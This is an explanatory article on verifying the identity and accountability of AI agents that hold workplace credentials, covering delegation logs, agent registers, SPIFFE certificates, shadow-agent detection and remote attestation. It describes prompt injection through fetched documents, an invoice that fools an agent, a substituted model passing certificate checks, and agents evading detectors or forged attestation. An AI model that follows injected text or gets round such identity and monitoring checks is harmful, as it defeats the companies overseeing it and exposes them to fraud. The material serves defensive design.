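# Verifying the identity and accountability of AI agents that hold workplace credentials

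## What has to be proved about an agent that holds workplace credentials

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that chooses and carries out actions through tools and accounts, with limited human direction. Companies now give agents access to the systems their staff use, such as email, customer records and accounting software. An agent needs a credential to enter these systems, which is anything a system accepts as grounds for access, such as a password, key, certificate or token. The credential often belongs to an employee, and the agent works under that employee's name. If a payment goes to the wrong bank account, the company has to find out whether the employee or the agent sent it, and on whose authority.

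Identity and access management is the branch of computer security that deals with these questions. It is decades older than AI agents, and most proposals for controlling agents borrow from it.

### How a company system decides whom to let in

Maya, a hypothetical clerk, works in accounts payable, the department that pays a company's suppliers. Her account in the finance system records who she is and what she may do. When she signs in with a password and a code from her phone, the system checks that she is the account holder, which is called authentication. When she asks to pay an invoice, the system decides whether her account permits that action, which is called authorisation. She does not have to enter her password again for every action because, after sign-in, her browser holds an access token, a usually short-lived piece of data that a service accepts as proof that a request is permitted.

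OAuth is the standard that lets a program obtain such a token without learning the user's password. Suppose Maya wants a scheduling program to read her work calendar. The program sends her to her company's sign-in page, where she signs in and sees what access the program is requesting. If she agrees, the company's authorisation server issues the program a token with a scope, which is the set of actions and resources that a credential permits. Here the scope is "read the calendar". The program attaches the token to each request, and the calendar service checks that the token is genuine, that it has not expired and that its scope covers the request. Maya can later withdraw the permission without changing her password.

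All of this works well when the company knows what is using the account. Maya is a person whom the company hired and can question. An ordinary program follows steps that a developer fixed in advance, so an administrator can work out what it needs and grant only that. An agent is not a person, and nobody writes down its steps beforehand. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) describes an architecture in which an agent takes instructions, fetches further material based on them, passes it to a model, and may repeat this loop several times before it acts. An agent told to clear a backlog of invoices might search Maya's mail for a missing order number, or it might edit the supplier's record so that the numbers match. Both requests would arrive with a valid token. The material it fetches can also redirect it, since a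 document may contain text that the model treats as an instruction (a prompt injection).

### Two log lines

Maya's company gives her an agent that matches supplier invoices to purchase orders and prepares payments of up to €5,000. Many invoices arrive as PDF files, and to read those the agent calls a second agent. One morning it prepares a payment of €4,180. If it has signed in with Maya's password, the finance system writes something like this:

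```
10:42:07  user=maya  action=prepare_payment  invoice=20817  amount=EUR 4180
```

This is impersonation: the agent acts under a person's identity, and the service has only the person on record. The line would be identical if Maya had prepared the payment by hand. The alternative is delegation, in which the agent acts under its own identity with authority received from a principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. The same payment then leaves a different trace:

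```
10:42:07  actor=invoice-agent  on_behalf_of=maya  action=prepare_payment  invoice=20817  amount=EUR 4180
```

An investigator who reads the second line knows that software prepared the payment and that Maya was its principal. How a token can carry both names, even when one agent calls another, is a separate technical question. The second line does not mention the agent that read the PDF, where a misread bank account number would have come from. It also does not show which version of the invoice agent was running that morning, or whether Maya's permission covered this supplier.

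A full account of the payment would have to answer five questions.

1. Which software acted? The invoice agent consists of a model, a set of instructions and some tools, and a change to any of them can change what it does with an invoice.
2. Which running copy of it? The company may run the same agent for forty clerks. If one copy has taken in a malicious PDF, the security team needs to stop that copy and can leave the other thirty-nine at work.
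3. For whom did it act? The principal here is Maya. She need not be the agent's owner, the named person in the organisation who answers for its existence, access and removal. That may be a manager who has never seen the invoice.
4. With what authority? The answer includes the €5,000 limit, the systems the agent may reach, and who granted the permission and when.
5. What did it do? This takes an audit record, a stored statement of an action, grant or approval, made so that someone can check it later.

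Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A certificate can establish that the approved software is running without establishing whose invoices it is working on. A token can tie a request to Maya even when a tampered copy of the agent presents it. *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* (Flanagan, 2026), a guide to the competing technical proposals, draws much the same distinctions. Under identity, it separates the software, the instance of that software, the operator and the principal. It covers the agent's mission, the evidence available for a decision, and the policy that determines the decision under separate headings.

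Better answers also reveal more about the people involved. After a November 2026 meeting of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards, Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, asked why anyone wants to identify agents and how doing so affects the people they act for. For example, a complete record of what Maya's agent did, and when, is also a fairly complete record of her working day.

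### What companies do now

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes much of the security guidance that American agencies and companies follow. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of 27 August 2026, says early users of agents are repeating mistakes that identity specialists have tried to prevent for decades. The post draws on public comments and on conversations with people in the field. It is evidence of what goes wrong, but it has no figures on how common each mistake is.

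The first problem on the list is credential sharing, where people give an agent their own personal or corporate password because that is the fastest way to get it working. This produces the first of the two log lines above. The company also loses non-repudiation, which is evidence strong enough that a party cannot credibly deny having acted or approved. Maya could make a fraudulent payment herself and blame the agent, or be blamed for a payment she knew nothing about, and the finance system's log would look the same either way. NIST says non-repudiation matters most for financial transactions and the sharing of health information. Its remedy is to give each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, and to bind them to the identity of the user or system that operates it.

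Long-lived keys cause a different failure. An API key is a fixed string that a program sends with its requests to a service. Many access tokens work the same way, as "bearer" tokens that anyone who has them can use. Developers leave keys and tokens in configuration files and logs, where other people and programs can read them. A request made with one therefore shows only that the sender had it. Agents make the problem worse, because many of them run only briefly but their keys keep working afterward. The older standards already partly solve this with tokens that expire quickly and work only for a holder who can also prove possession of a separate cryptographic key.

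NIST is mostly concerned about the damage an agent with broad access can do. An agent works faster than a person and tries several routes to its goal, and if its permissions are wide, one of those routes may result in a deleted dataset. Broad access also weakens accountability. If Maya's agent holds every permission that Maya holds, almost anything it does is authorised, so an investigator learns almost nothing from the answer to the fourth question.

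Running an agent on an employee's own computer, under the employee's own login, combines several of these faults. The agent impersonates the user and inherits all of the user's access, often with keys stored in local files. The company also struggles to keep a central register of agents that exist only on people's laptops. Developers like this arrangement for its convenience, and NIST expects it to persist. The post does not accept human approval as a general cure, since people who face too many requests start to click "allow" by reflex.

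An employee who shares a password with an agent may simply want the invoices done by noon, or may be hiding from the employer that an agent does the work. The available tools are also part of the problem. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which maintains widely used sign-in standards, told NIST in a submission on agent security that agent systems need detailed responses from identity infrastructure that is still maturing in use. A company that wants to record whom an agent is acting for may find that its finance software has no field for it.

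### The NIST project

The August post belongs to a larger effort at the National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), the part of NIST that builds working examples of secure systems from commercial products. The effort began with the concept paper by Booth and colleagues, open for comment from 5 February to 2 April 2026. The paper consists largely of questions, some very basic. What information belongs in an agent's identity, and should it be fixed or change with the task? What counts as strong authentication for an agent? How can a company tie an agent's action back to a human authorisation so that nobody can later deny it?

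Booth and colleagues limit the first phase to agents inside an organisation that can see and control both the agent and the systems it uses, which is a narrower scope than the paper's title suggests. They propose three settings, which are everyday office work, security analysis and software development. Maya's agent belongs to the first. The first phase would not cover a supplier's agent that wrote to hers from outside, because they leave external agents from untrusted sources for later. The standards under consideration include OAuth; SPIFFE, a framework that issues cryptographic identities to running pieces of software; and the Model Context Protocol, a common way for AI models to find and use outside tools, which relies on OAuth for authorisation. The planned end product is a practice guide with worked examples from the centre's laboratories.

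Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, the abstract of a conference talk on 10 November, reported over 600 formal responses and still called the demonstration project "planned". On 15 September, NIST (2026) had finalised its general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse, which the August post had cited as a draft. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed on 27 October, continuing the series that the August post had opened. The project's page, the NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, announces a summary of the comments and an online resource hub. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the US government's current term for AI.) The page lists the project's status as "Soliciting Comments", with feedback now welcome on a rolling basis. Nine months after the concept paper, the project had given companies principles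 and a summary of comments, but not the practice guide.

### Whether identity is the right foundation

NIST holds that secure agent systems will be built on the established standards. The practical argument for this is that companies already run OAuth and SPIFFE, and that the faults described in the August post are mostly failures to use what is already available. *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper the OpenID Foundation published in October 2025, is more cautious. It finds that current frameworks handle simple agent scenarios, but it treats delegated authority and identities designed for agents as unsolved problems.

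Critics think the emphasis is wrong. One reader objected beneath the NIST post that permissions "control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission". Another pointed out that the work as a whole can drift from what the person originally approved even when every identity is known and every authorisation is valid. *Intent, Not Identity* (Reyzelman, 2026) makes a similar complaint about the identity layer being built for agents on the open web, which will tell a site who an agent is but not whether to let it in. Some critics go further and want a new architecture. A commenter from Hushmesh, which is developing one, argued that an agent inherits the weaknesses of whichever organisation runs it, and that these weaknesses add up when agents from several organisations work together.

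The objection about reach is correct, as Maya's agent shows. Suppose a fraudster sends an invoice for €4,900 that copies a real supplier's layout and order number but gives a different bank account. The agent matches it to the order and prepares the payment. The payment passes every check because the agent's identity is genuine, its authority from Maya is valid, and the sum is under the limit.

The checks were still useful. The limit capped the payment at €5,000 no matter how thoroughly the invoice had fooled the agent, and a delegation record would let the company find the other payments that the same copy of the agent had prepared. The gap also existed before AI. Maya's permissions didn't determine whether she would pay a false invoice, so the company relied on her judgement and on the fact that she could lose her job. An agent doesn't face that risk and its judgement is in doubt, so the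 company has to rely more on checks at the moment of action.

The critics want such checks, but it is difficult to say what the checks should test. A finance system can apply the rule "amount under €5,000" to a request, but it can apply "pay only genuine invoices" only if somebody turns that rule into conditions that software can verify, such as a match between the bank account on the invoice and the one on file. Booth and colleagues raised the general problem in February, when they asked the public how to establish the least access an agent needs if nobody can fully predict its actions at deployment.

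## Finding the agents in use and giving each its own identity

The €5,000 limit on Maya's agent works because her company set the agent up and knows it exists. An agent that a colleague installed on a laptop last week has no limit, no owner and no log entries of its own. A company has to find the agents already in use before it can give them identities.

### OpenClaw in the workplace

OpenClaw is a free, open-source agent created by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger. It had two earlier names before becoming OpenClaw in late January 2026. It runs on the user's own computer, where it can read email, manage a calendar, organise files and execute commands. Goldman (2026) explained in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* that users extend it with add-ons called "skills", and that the agent decides when to use them and how to combine them. A small mistake in its permissions can therefore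 have large effects.

Within weeks, companies began restricting OpenClaw. Seo (2026), in *AI Freely Controls Computers*, reported on 9 February that three South Korean technology companies, Naver, Kakao and Danggeun, had done so. Kakao's notice covered its internal network and work devices. A Wired report, excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use*, described a start-up founder who told his 20 employees to keep the program off company hardware and "away from work-linked accounts". A Meta executive gave his team a similar warning and said they could lose their jobs, but this was not a stated company-wide ban.

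One security specialist Goldman interviewed that month expected large companies to adopt such a program slowly. By March, Anthropic, Nvidia, Perplexity and others were still rushing to release agents of this kind that businesses might accept, according to Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026). A business edition of OpenClaw followed in October, which Monitor's *OpenClaw z novo poslovno različico rešuje ugled izvirnega izdelka* (2026) presented as an attempt to repair OpenClaw's reputation after many IT departments had banned the original.

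A company can use a memo to inform honest employees that agents are banned. To find out whether anyone is breaking the ban, it has to be able to detect an agent on a laptop, which is hard.

### What a detector can see

Network traffic shows an agent as an encrypted connection to a model provider, with little sign of what the agent is and none of which program opened the connection. Software inventories list installed products, so they can miss a home-made agent, which may be a script of a few dozen lines that nobody installed.

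The remaining way to detect an agent is by its behaviour. An agent holds a connection to a remote service and runs commands between messages. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, a November study of unapproved agents on Windows computers, point out that a developer who downloads a code package produces much the same pattern. They call two programs behavioural twins if they act identically and differ only in the service they connect to. If one twin connects to an AI model and the other to a package library, a detector that looks only at behaviour must classify both the same way, so it either misses the agent or raises a false alarm.

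Canale and Soulis sort agents into nine classes, including packaged products such as desktop applications and AI code editors, local model runtimes, agentic browsers, home-made scripts and the supporting servers that agents call. They also list six layers of evidence on a computer: the identity of the software, its running processes, its network connections, installation records, configuration files and traces of past use. Claude Code, a commercial coding agent, left evidence in all six layers on their test machine. A short Python script that behaved the same way left evidence in two layers, through a network connection and a command shell.

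Their program, Agent Detector, combines the layers. It scans once an hour, using a catalogue of 39 tools and 184 entries for the network addresses of AI services. Its main rule for home-made agents is that a process that connects to a known AI service and has started a command shell is probably an agent. To identify the service, the program first checks the computer's DNS cache, a short-lived list of recently looked-up internet names. If that fails, it checks whether the address lies in a range that a provider has reserved for its AI service. The program never reads prompts or files and never blocks anything. It shows the user a notice listing the unapproved tools, which the user must acknowledge.

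Canale and Soulis wrote 12 synthetic agents and ran them on one laptop alongside nine harmless workloads, three of which matched agents in behaviour. They repeated the test five times and counted an agent as found if the detector caught it in most runs. They compared Agent Detector with a list of product names and with two rules that used behaviour alone.

| Detector | Agents found (of 12) | Harmless workloads flagged (of 9) |
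|---|---|---|
| Product names only | 0 | 0 |
| Behaviour, known script interpreters | 9 | 4 |
| Behaviour, any program | 10 | 4 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 |

The perfect score in the last row is less impressive than it looks. Canale and Soulis had corrected two of the program's rules after seeing it fail on these same cases, and two of the agents appeared in only three of five runs. With 12 agents, the 95% confidence interval for the detection rate extends down to 74%. The scans also ran within seconds of each agent's start, when the evidence was fresh.

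In further experiments closer to working conditions, an agent that connected only now and then showed up in 15 of 40 scans at random moments. The detector relies on the DNS cache to identify providers that share their addresses with unrelated websites, and it lost track of every agent using those providers within five minutes, although the connections stayed open. An hourly scan would usually miss such an agent. The detector also missed an agent that ran for five seconds, one inside a Linux environment on the same laptop, and one that reached its model through a relay not listed in the catalogue. It cannot find agents that run entirely in a provider's cloud, because they leave no trace on the laptop.

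A catalogue of agents can quickly become outdated. The version tested, dated November 2026, had no entry for OpenClaw, which Kakao had restricted in February, so only the general rules could have detected it. Microsoft's Defender for Endpoint does list OpenClaw among the local agents it discovers, but according to Canale and Soulis, Microsoft's discovery works from a list of named products, which leaves out home-made scripts.

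The two products also treat employees differently. According to Microsoft's deployment guidance, "end users are not notified or affected" by its scans. Canale and Soulis chose the notice partly because most people who run an unapproved agent mean no harm and may not know the policy. Even their program records, hour by hour, when each person works with an agent. In France, employers must tell staff about such monitoring beforehand, and companies with at least fifty employees must consult their works council.

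Canale and Soulis offer a model for estimating how much partial detection helps. Let *X* be the number of unapproved tools and scripts in a company in month *t*, and *A* the number of employees who use an unapproved agent. Each month, each of these employees creates *ρ* new items through the agent, and the company retires a share *δ* of the existing items. A fraction *φ* of the items are themselves agents, and each of these creates further items at a rate *σ*.

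*X*(*t*+1) = (1 − *δ* + *σφ*) · *X*(*t*) + *ρ* · *A*(*t*)

If *σφ* is larger than *δ*, the stock grows exponentially. With *σφ* at 0.10 and *δ* at 0.05, it grows by 5% a month even if no one creates anything new. Raising *δ* to 0.15 stops the exponential growth, but with *ρ* at 0.5 the stock still settles at 0.5 ÷ (0.15 − 0.10), or ten items per employee once everyone uses agents. These numbers are illustrative, and Canale and Soulis know of no measurement of *σ*. The model does explain why they call detection necessary but insufficient. A company cannot deliberately retire items it has not found, but it also has to slow the rate at which new ones appear, for instance by offering approved agents.

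### The register entry

A company that finds an agent can remove it, replace it with an approved one or start managing it. An agent that stays needs an entry in a register. The entry for Maya's agent might read as follows.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Name | Invoice agent, accounts payable |
| Owner | Head of accounts payable; deputy: finance systems manager |
| Purpose | Match supplier invoices to purchase orders and prepare payments |
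| Model and version | Exact model version; instructions, revision 12; last change 14 October 2026 |
| Tools | Invoice mailbox, purchase-order database, finance system, PDF-reading agent |
| Scope | Read invoices and orders; prepare payments up to €5,000; no releasing of payments, no changes to suppliers' bank details |
| Expiry | 31 March 2027, unless the owner renews |
| Shut-off contact | Finance IT duty desk, at any hour |

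Maya's name is deliberately absent because the agent serves forty clerks, and the record of each payment should show which of them it was working for. The owner and the shut-off contact are separate because an agent can misbehave at three in the morning, when the head of accounts payable is asleep. The duty desk needs the authority to stop it without asking. The version field goes out of date soonest because the owner has to update it after every new model or reworded instruction.

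*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposed identifiers that would lead anyone dealing with an AI system to information about it, partly because people may not know whom to contact to shut down a malfunctioning system. Canale and Soulis note that such proposals depend on agents carrying an identifier or running where someone keeps logs. The script on a colleague's laptop has no identifier and runs where nobody keeps logs.

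Governments now recommend registers of AI agents and a separate identity for each agent. On 1 May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and the cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The guidance, published by the Australian Cyber Security Centre as *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), treats accountability as a separate category of risk. According to GovCIO Media & Research's *What New Guidance Says For Securing Agentic AI Systems*, its central recommendation on identity is that developers should build each agent with a distinct identity and its own keys and certificates. *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, adds that organisations should keep authenticating agents throughout their interactions.

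The agencies also want a trusted registry of all active agents. jcmunera's *Inside the New Joint Cyber Agency Guidance on Agentic AI* describes how organisations should compare that registry with the agents running and refuse any that are missing from it. Refusal works only if the agent signs in under its own identity, because the finance system will admit an unregistered agent as Maya if it uses Maya's password.

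Coverage of the guidance often treats giving each agent a distinct identity and giving it a human owner as one requirement, but they are separate. A certificate can distinguish the invoice agent from thousands of other programs even if nobody is responsible for renewing it. The plainest demand for an owner comes from a commentator named Surace, whom Enterprise Security Tech quoted as saying that "every agent should have a human owner" and that someone should sign off on what it can do. "Identity" can also mean something weaker than a cryptographic key. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency tells government teams to give each agent a unique identity "by establishing distinct roles, responsibilities, and access privileges", which a team could do on paper.

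Few figures show how far companies have got, and those available measure related practices rather than how many companies keep registers of their agents. Canale and Soulis report that IBM's 2025 study of organisations that had suffered a data breach found that 37% had policies to manage AI or detect its unapproved use. A security vendor that studied its own customers reported that their security teams could see roughly a third of AI use, but the vendor sells tools for detecting the rest. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites a finding that 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities and that 45.6% run them on shared API keys. The paper does not describe the respondents, so these figures are weak evidence of how common each practice is.

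The US Marine Corps, for example, is just starting this work. Its AI lead, Christopher Clark, told a forum that hackathon participants would help build a registry of agents, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Marine Corps Eyes AI Agent Registry to Rein in Shadow AI*. He hoped the registry would reduce the number of agents and show who had which, and said much work remained on identity.

### Issuing the identity

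Any program can claim to match the description in a register entry, so the invoice agent needs proof of its identity to present to the finance system. SPIFFE, which Booth and colleagues at NIST are considering, provides this proof without giving the agent a password to keep. SPIRE, the open-source software that implements SPIFFE, would handle Maya's agent as follows.

1. An administrator writes a rule on the company's SPIRE server. Any process that runs from the invoice agent's approved software package, under its designated system account and on the finance servers, may have the name `finance/invoice-agent`.
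2. A small SPIRE program on each finance server proves to the central server which machine it is running on, for example with a document signed by the cloud provider.
3. The invoice agent starts and asks the local program for an identity. It presents no secret.
4. The local program asks the operating system which process is calling, and compares the answer with the administrator's rule.
5. If they match, the agent receives a private key and a certificate that carries its name and the company's digital signature. By default the certificate lasts an hour, and SPIRE replaces it before it expires.
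6. The agent connects to the finance system, presents the certificate and proves that it holds the matching key. The finance system checks the signature and learns the agent's name.

This removes the long-lived key in a configuration file. A thief who copies the certificate and its private key can use them for an hour at most, unless the thief can keep obtaining new ones. Otsuka and colleagues rate SPIFFE as ready for production and the most mature option for authentication, but note that it covers only identity. The certificate lets the finance system recognise an approved process, but it does not limit what that process may do or guarantee what it will do next.

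Requests also rarely go directly from the agent to the system it is using. The certificate protects one connection, and if there is a gateway between the agent and the finance system, the agent's connection ends at the gateway. The IETF's Workload Identity in Multi System Environments (WIMSE) working group deals with such cases. Its drafts put the identity in the request itself, as a signed token tied to a key, with fresh proof that the sender holds the key. The finance system can then check who sent the request even after it has passed through the gateway or from one cloud provider to another. Otsuka and colleagues also describe AIMS, an individual proposal to the group that would add rules for managing an agent from enrolment to removal. Its security sections were still unfinished when they reviewed it in April 2026.

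The company directory links agents to people. It is the database that a company's systems use to look up accounts and the groups they belong to. Directories have long held accounts for programs as well as staff, and an agent can have an account too, with a link to its register entry and its owner. Microsoft's directory, Entra, also has a separate type of identity for agents. An administrator creates these identities from a shared template, called a blueprint, and records a human sponsor for them.

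Many older systems accept only a password. Companies often keep these passwords in a vault, a program that stores secrets and hands them out according to rules. Otsuka and colleagues note that HashiCorp's Vault added SPIFFE authentication in version 1.21. An agent can therefore use its certificate to identify itself to the vault and collect the password for an older system, so the company no longer has to store that password in the agent's settings.

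### One identity for how much?

The rule in step 1 gave the name `finance/invoice-agent` to every process that matched it. If forty copies of the agent are running, each gets its own key, but all forty certificates carry the same name. Otsuka and colleagues say workload identity can distinguish thousands of simultaneous copies. In practice, this is true only if the company includes something unique to each copy in its name or logs which certificate each request used.

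At the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco, a joint session of the OAuth and WIMSE groups discussed the same ambiguity. OAuth gives every program that requests tokens a client identifier. Flanagan reported that people have not always been precise about whether this identifier stands for a piece of software or one running instance of it. The difference seldom matters for an ordinary calendar program, but for agents it determines what the company can switch off.

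| One identity per | What it covers at Maya's company | What the company can stop separately | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product | The vendor's invoice agent, in every department | All use of the product | Accounts payable and the travel desk look alike |
| Deployment | The accounts payable set-up, with its tools and limits | That department's agent | One misled copy looks like the other thirty-nine |
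| Running copy | The copy now working for Maya | That copy | Names appear and vanish all day |
| Task | The handling of invoice 20817 | That one job | Very many identities to issue and store |

Permissions fit best at the level of the deployment, because all forty copies do the same job under the same €5,000 limit, and nobody wants to set the limit forty times. Investigation needs the running copy, since a malicious PDF misleads the copy that read it. Tasks are the most numerous. If each clerk's agent handles sixty invoices a day, one identity per task means 2,400 new identities daily, nearly all of which nobody will look at again. For routine work a task number in the log does the same job more cheaply. A separate identity for a task makes sense when the task carries unusual authority, such as a single payment above the normal limit. With these choices, the log line for Maya's payment would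 grow by two items:

```
10:42:07  actor=finance/invoice-agent  copy=17  task=20817-1  on_behalf_of=maya  action=prepare_payment  invoice=20817  amount=EUR 4180
```

Sub-agents make the choice harder. The PDF reader that Maya's agent calls is a standing service with its own software, so it can have its own register entry and certificate. Other sub-agents exist for only a few seconds. An agent with a difficult invoice might start one helper to search the mail and another to check past orders. If both run inside the agent's own process, SPIFFE cannot separate them, because SPIRE issues identities to processes. The company can make the agent start each helper as a separate process, which takes time and effort, or let the agent label the helpers itself. Those labels are only as reliable as the agent that writes them, so they are poor evidence if the company needs to investigate that agent.

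Flanagan used the sub-agent to ask how much the receiving service needs to know. She answered that not everyone in a transaction needs every identity, and that a service can sometimes check an agent's authority without learning who granted it. She also worried that stable identifiers would let different services piece together one person's activities. This is a reason for Maya's company to keep the detailed names internal. The finance system and the company's own logs can hold the copy number and Maya's name, while a supplier's website that the agent visits may need only proof that the agent works for the company.

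### Identities that no company issues

So far Maya's company has issued every identity itself. Some researchers think this will not work once agents deal with strangers. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentDID* that agents appear on demand, move between platforms and meet agents they have never dealt with before, so a central registration office becomes a bottleneck and limits where they can operate.

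Their alternative uses decentralised identifiers, or DIDs, which their holder can create without a central registry. The scheme has four roles. A controller generates a pair of keys for the agent and records its identifier on a blockchain, a shared public ledger where anyone can look up the public key. An issuer checks facts about the agent, such as whether it may place orders for a certain company, and signs them as a credential. The agent is the holder of that credential. Another agent, the verifier, sends the holder a fresh random number. The holder signs the number together with the credential, which shows that it has the private key now and is not replaying an old message. Xu and colleagues add questions about the agent's present condition, such as its workload and whether its context is still valid, because a correctly identified agent can still misstate what it can do.

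In reported tests on Sepolia, a test network for the Ethereum blockchain, the system had delays in the range of seconds and transaction costs below one US dollar. Those figures suit an identity that lasts for months much better than one for a helper agent that runs for five seconds. At 2,400 tasks a day, even three cents per task would total $72 a day.

The case against existing systems is also weaker than Xu and colleagues make it. They compare AgentDID with Kerberos, SAML, OAuth and similar systems, but leave out SPIFFE, which already gives short-lived identities to software on demand. Their scheme also still relies on trusted parties, because its security assumes that the controller and the issuer do their work correctly. Maya's company would be the controller, the issuer and the owner of every verifying system, so it would be paying for a public ledger to establish trust between its own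 systems.

Company-issued identities are the better choice there and probably also between a company and a few regular partners, who can exchange the public keys that verify each other's certificates. Decentralised identifiers have a stronger case where an agent deals with hundreds of organisations that share no directory, and where its identity has to survive a change of provider. A supplier's agent that sends invoices to many customers is a plausible example. Even then, Maya's company would have to decide whose signature it accepts as proof that the agent belongs to the supplier. The agencies' guidance does not prescribe one approach. According to jcmunera, its options include managed identities, decentralised identifiers and conventional certificates.

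### Shared, copied and orphaned identities

Shared service accounts are the oldest problem that undermines efforts to give each agent its own identity. A service account is an account for a program, and a busy team may let several agents use the same one because it already has the right permissions. The log then records their work under one name, even when they are reading invoices, answering travel requests and updating customer records, often at the same moment. The security team cannot stop a misbehaving agent without stopping the others. Shared accounts are also easier to overlook because there are so many non-human identities, a category that includes ordinary programs and keys as well as agents. Otsuka and colleagues cite an analysis of 27 million non-human identities that found 144 of them for every human one.

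Unlike Maya, an agent can be copied. Anyone with access to its files can start a second copy with the same instructions, and if the key is among the files, the copy has the same identity too. Otsuka and colleagues conclude that a company cannot prevent copies from sharing an identity unless it ties the identity to hardware, for example by keeping the key in a chip from which it cannot be extracted. Without such a chip, the company has to look for signs of copying. Two strong signs are one certificate in use on two machines at once and more live copies of an agent than there should be, such as forty-three instead of forty. Renewing certificates frequently also helps, because a copy on an unapproved machine fails the check in step 4 and has no valid certificate within the hour.

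Giving each agent its own identity is the right practice, but it is partly why agents become orphaned. An agent that signs in with Maya's password stops when she leaves and the company closes her account, whereas an agent with its own identity keeps running. If the head of accounts payable resigns, for example, the invoice agent keeps preparing payments, its certificate still renews every hour, and the register lists an owner who no longer works there. Because nothing fails, nobody investigates until something goes wrong, and by then nobody is clearly accountable for the agent.

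The company can catch this by comparing the register with the staff directory every night and flagging each agent whose owner's account has closed. A deputy then takes over the agent or shuts it down. If the comparison fails, the expiry date is the fallback. SPIRE keeps renewing the certificate for as long as the administrator's rule exists, so for the date to take effect, the rule has to expire on 31 March along with the register entry.

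## Checking which software is running behind an agent's identity

The invoice agent's certificate shows the finance system that a process holds the right private key. How that process handles an invoice depends on the model it calls, the code of its tools and its system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives with every task). SPIRE checked only the software package, the system account and the server before issuing the certificate. If someone edits a system prompt that the agent loads from a separate file, the package still matches, so SPIRE keeps renewing the certificate.

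In *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, Nguyen and Husain (2026) simulated eight organisations whose agents send each other requests. In one attack, they replaced an agent's approved model with GPT-3.5-Turbo, a much older one. Checks on keys and certificates stopped none of the 75 attempts, because the agent's key and certificate remained valid while the substitute did the agent's work.

### Remote attestation, step by step

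Attestation is signed evidence about what software is running and in what environment. In remote attestation, a service on one machine relies on such evidence about another machine. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, 2023), which the IETF published as RFC 9334, provides the usual vocabulary. It defines roles and leaves the message formats to other documents. For Maya's agent, the process could run as follows.

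1. Finance IT approves a release of the agent and computes a hash of each component. A hash is a short string calculated from a file, and changing one character of the file produces a different string. The approved hashes are the *reference values*.
2. The agent starts on a finance server. A separate, protected part of that server computes the same hashes from the files the agent actually loads. The server has the role of *attester*.
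3. The protected part signs the hashes together with a new random number, so that nobody can pass off yesterday's answer as today's. The signed package is the *evidence*.
4. A *verifier*, here a service that the security team runs, checks the signature and compares the hashes with the reference values. It also needs an *endorsement*, usually from the hardware manufacturer, that this type of machine measures and signs correctly.
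5. The verifier signs an *attestation result*, for example "approved release, prompt revision 12".
6. The finance system is the *relying party*. It can accept payments from the agent, let it read but not write, or refuse it altogether.

The software that takes the measurements could itself be corrupt, so RATS allows for layers, each of which measures the next before starting it. Code in read-only memory measures the program that starts the operating system, that program measures the operating system, and the operating system measures the agent. Nothing measures the bottom layer, so the verifier needs the manufacturer's endorsement.

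The result can reach the finance system by two routes. In the passport model, the agent collects a result from the verifier and shows it to every service it uses. In the background-check model, the agent gives its evidence to the finance system, which forwards it to the verifier. A passport avoids repeated checks, but it stays valid until it expires, even if someone alters the agent in the meantime. Background checks are more current but involve the verifier in every decision.

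### What the company can measure

| Part of the agent's work | Measurement | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Container image (the packaged program and its libraries) | Hash | Whether the approved code has flaws |
| System prompt file | Hash | How the model will interpret it |
| Tool list | Hash of the list and of any tool code on the server | What a remote tool is running |
| Model weights on the company's own servers | Hash | How the model will respond to a new invoice |
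| Model weights behind a vendor's interface | None | Which model answered |
| Invoices and mail read during the task | Hash, but no approved value to compare it with | Whether the text contains a malicious instruction |
| Intentions | None | What the agent will do next |

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine its output. A company that rents a model from a vendor never has the weights file, so it cannot hash it. The company can prove that the agent contacted the vendor's genuine address and asked for a particular version, but it has to trust the vendor about which weights produced the answer. Vendors publish model cards, which describe a model's training and test results, but Otsuka and colleagues point out that a model card gives no cryptographic guarantee that the deployed model is the one it describes.

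The PDF reader is a remote tool, so a clean measurement of the invoice agent does not cover it. Under RATS, a lead attester can collect evidence from the other components and pass it all to the verifier. Nguyen and Husain, however, checked only the first agent that each request reached.

### Hardware-protected execution

Someone who controls the server can defeat a software-only check by sending the approved hashes while running something else. Nguyen and Husain acknowledge that this weakness exists in their released software package, which gets its reports from the computer that hosts the agent.

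A trusted execution environment is a part of a computer that the hardware isolates from everything else on the machine. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) describes the three properties it provides. The hardware encrypts the environment's memory with keys that the operating system and the cloud operator never have, and it detects tampering with that memory. It also signs a measurement of the software loaded at launch, and anyone can trace the signature back to the manufacturer. Intel and AMD processors can protect a whole virtual machine this way, and recent NVIDIA chips extend the protection to the graphics processors (GPUs) that run models.

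With this hardware, a rogue administrator can still switch the agent off but should not be able to forge its measurements. The company now depends on the chip maker instead. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) assumes the hardware works correctly and excludes physical attacks and side channels, which are leaks through signals such as timing. The launch measurement also does not cover anything the agent loads later. If the system prompt is in a separate file, the measured program has to hash that file itself and include the hash in the evidence.

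### Using attestation to obtain an access token

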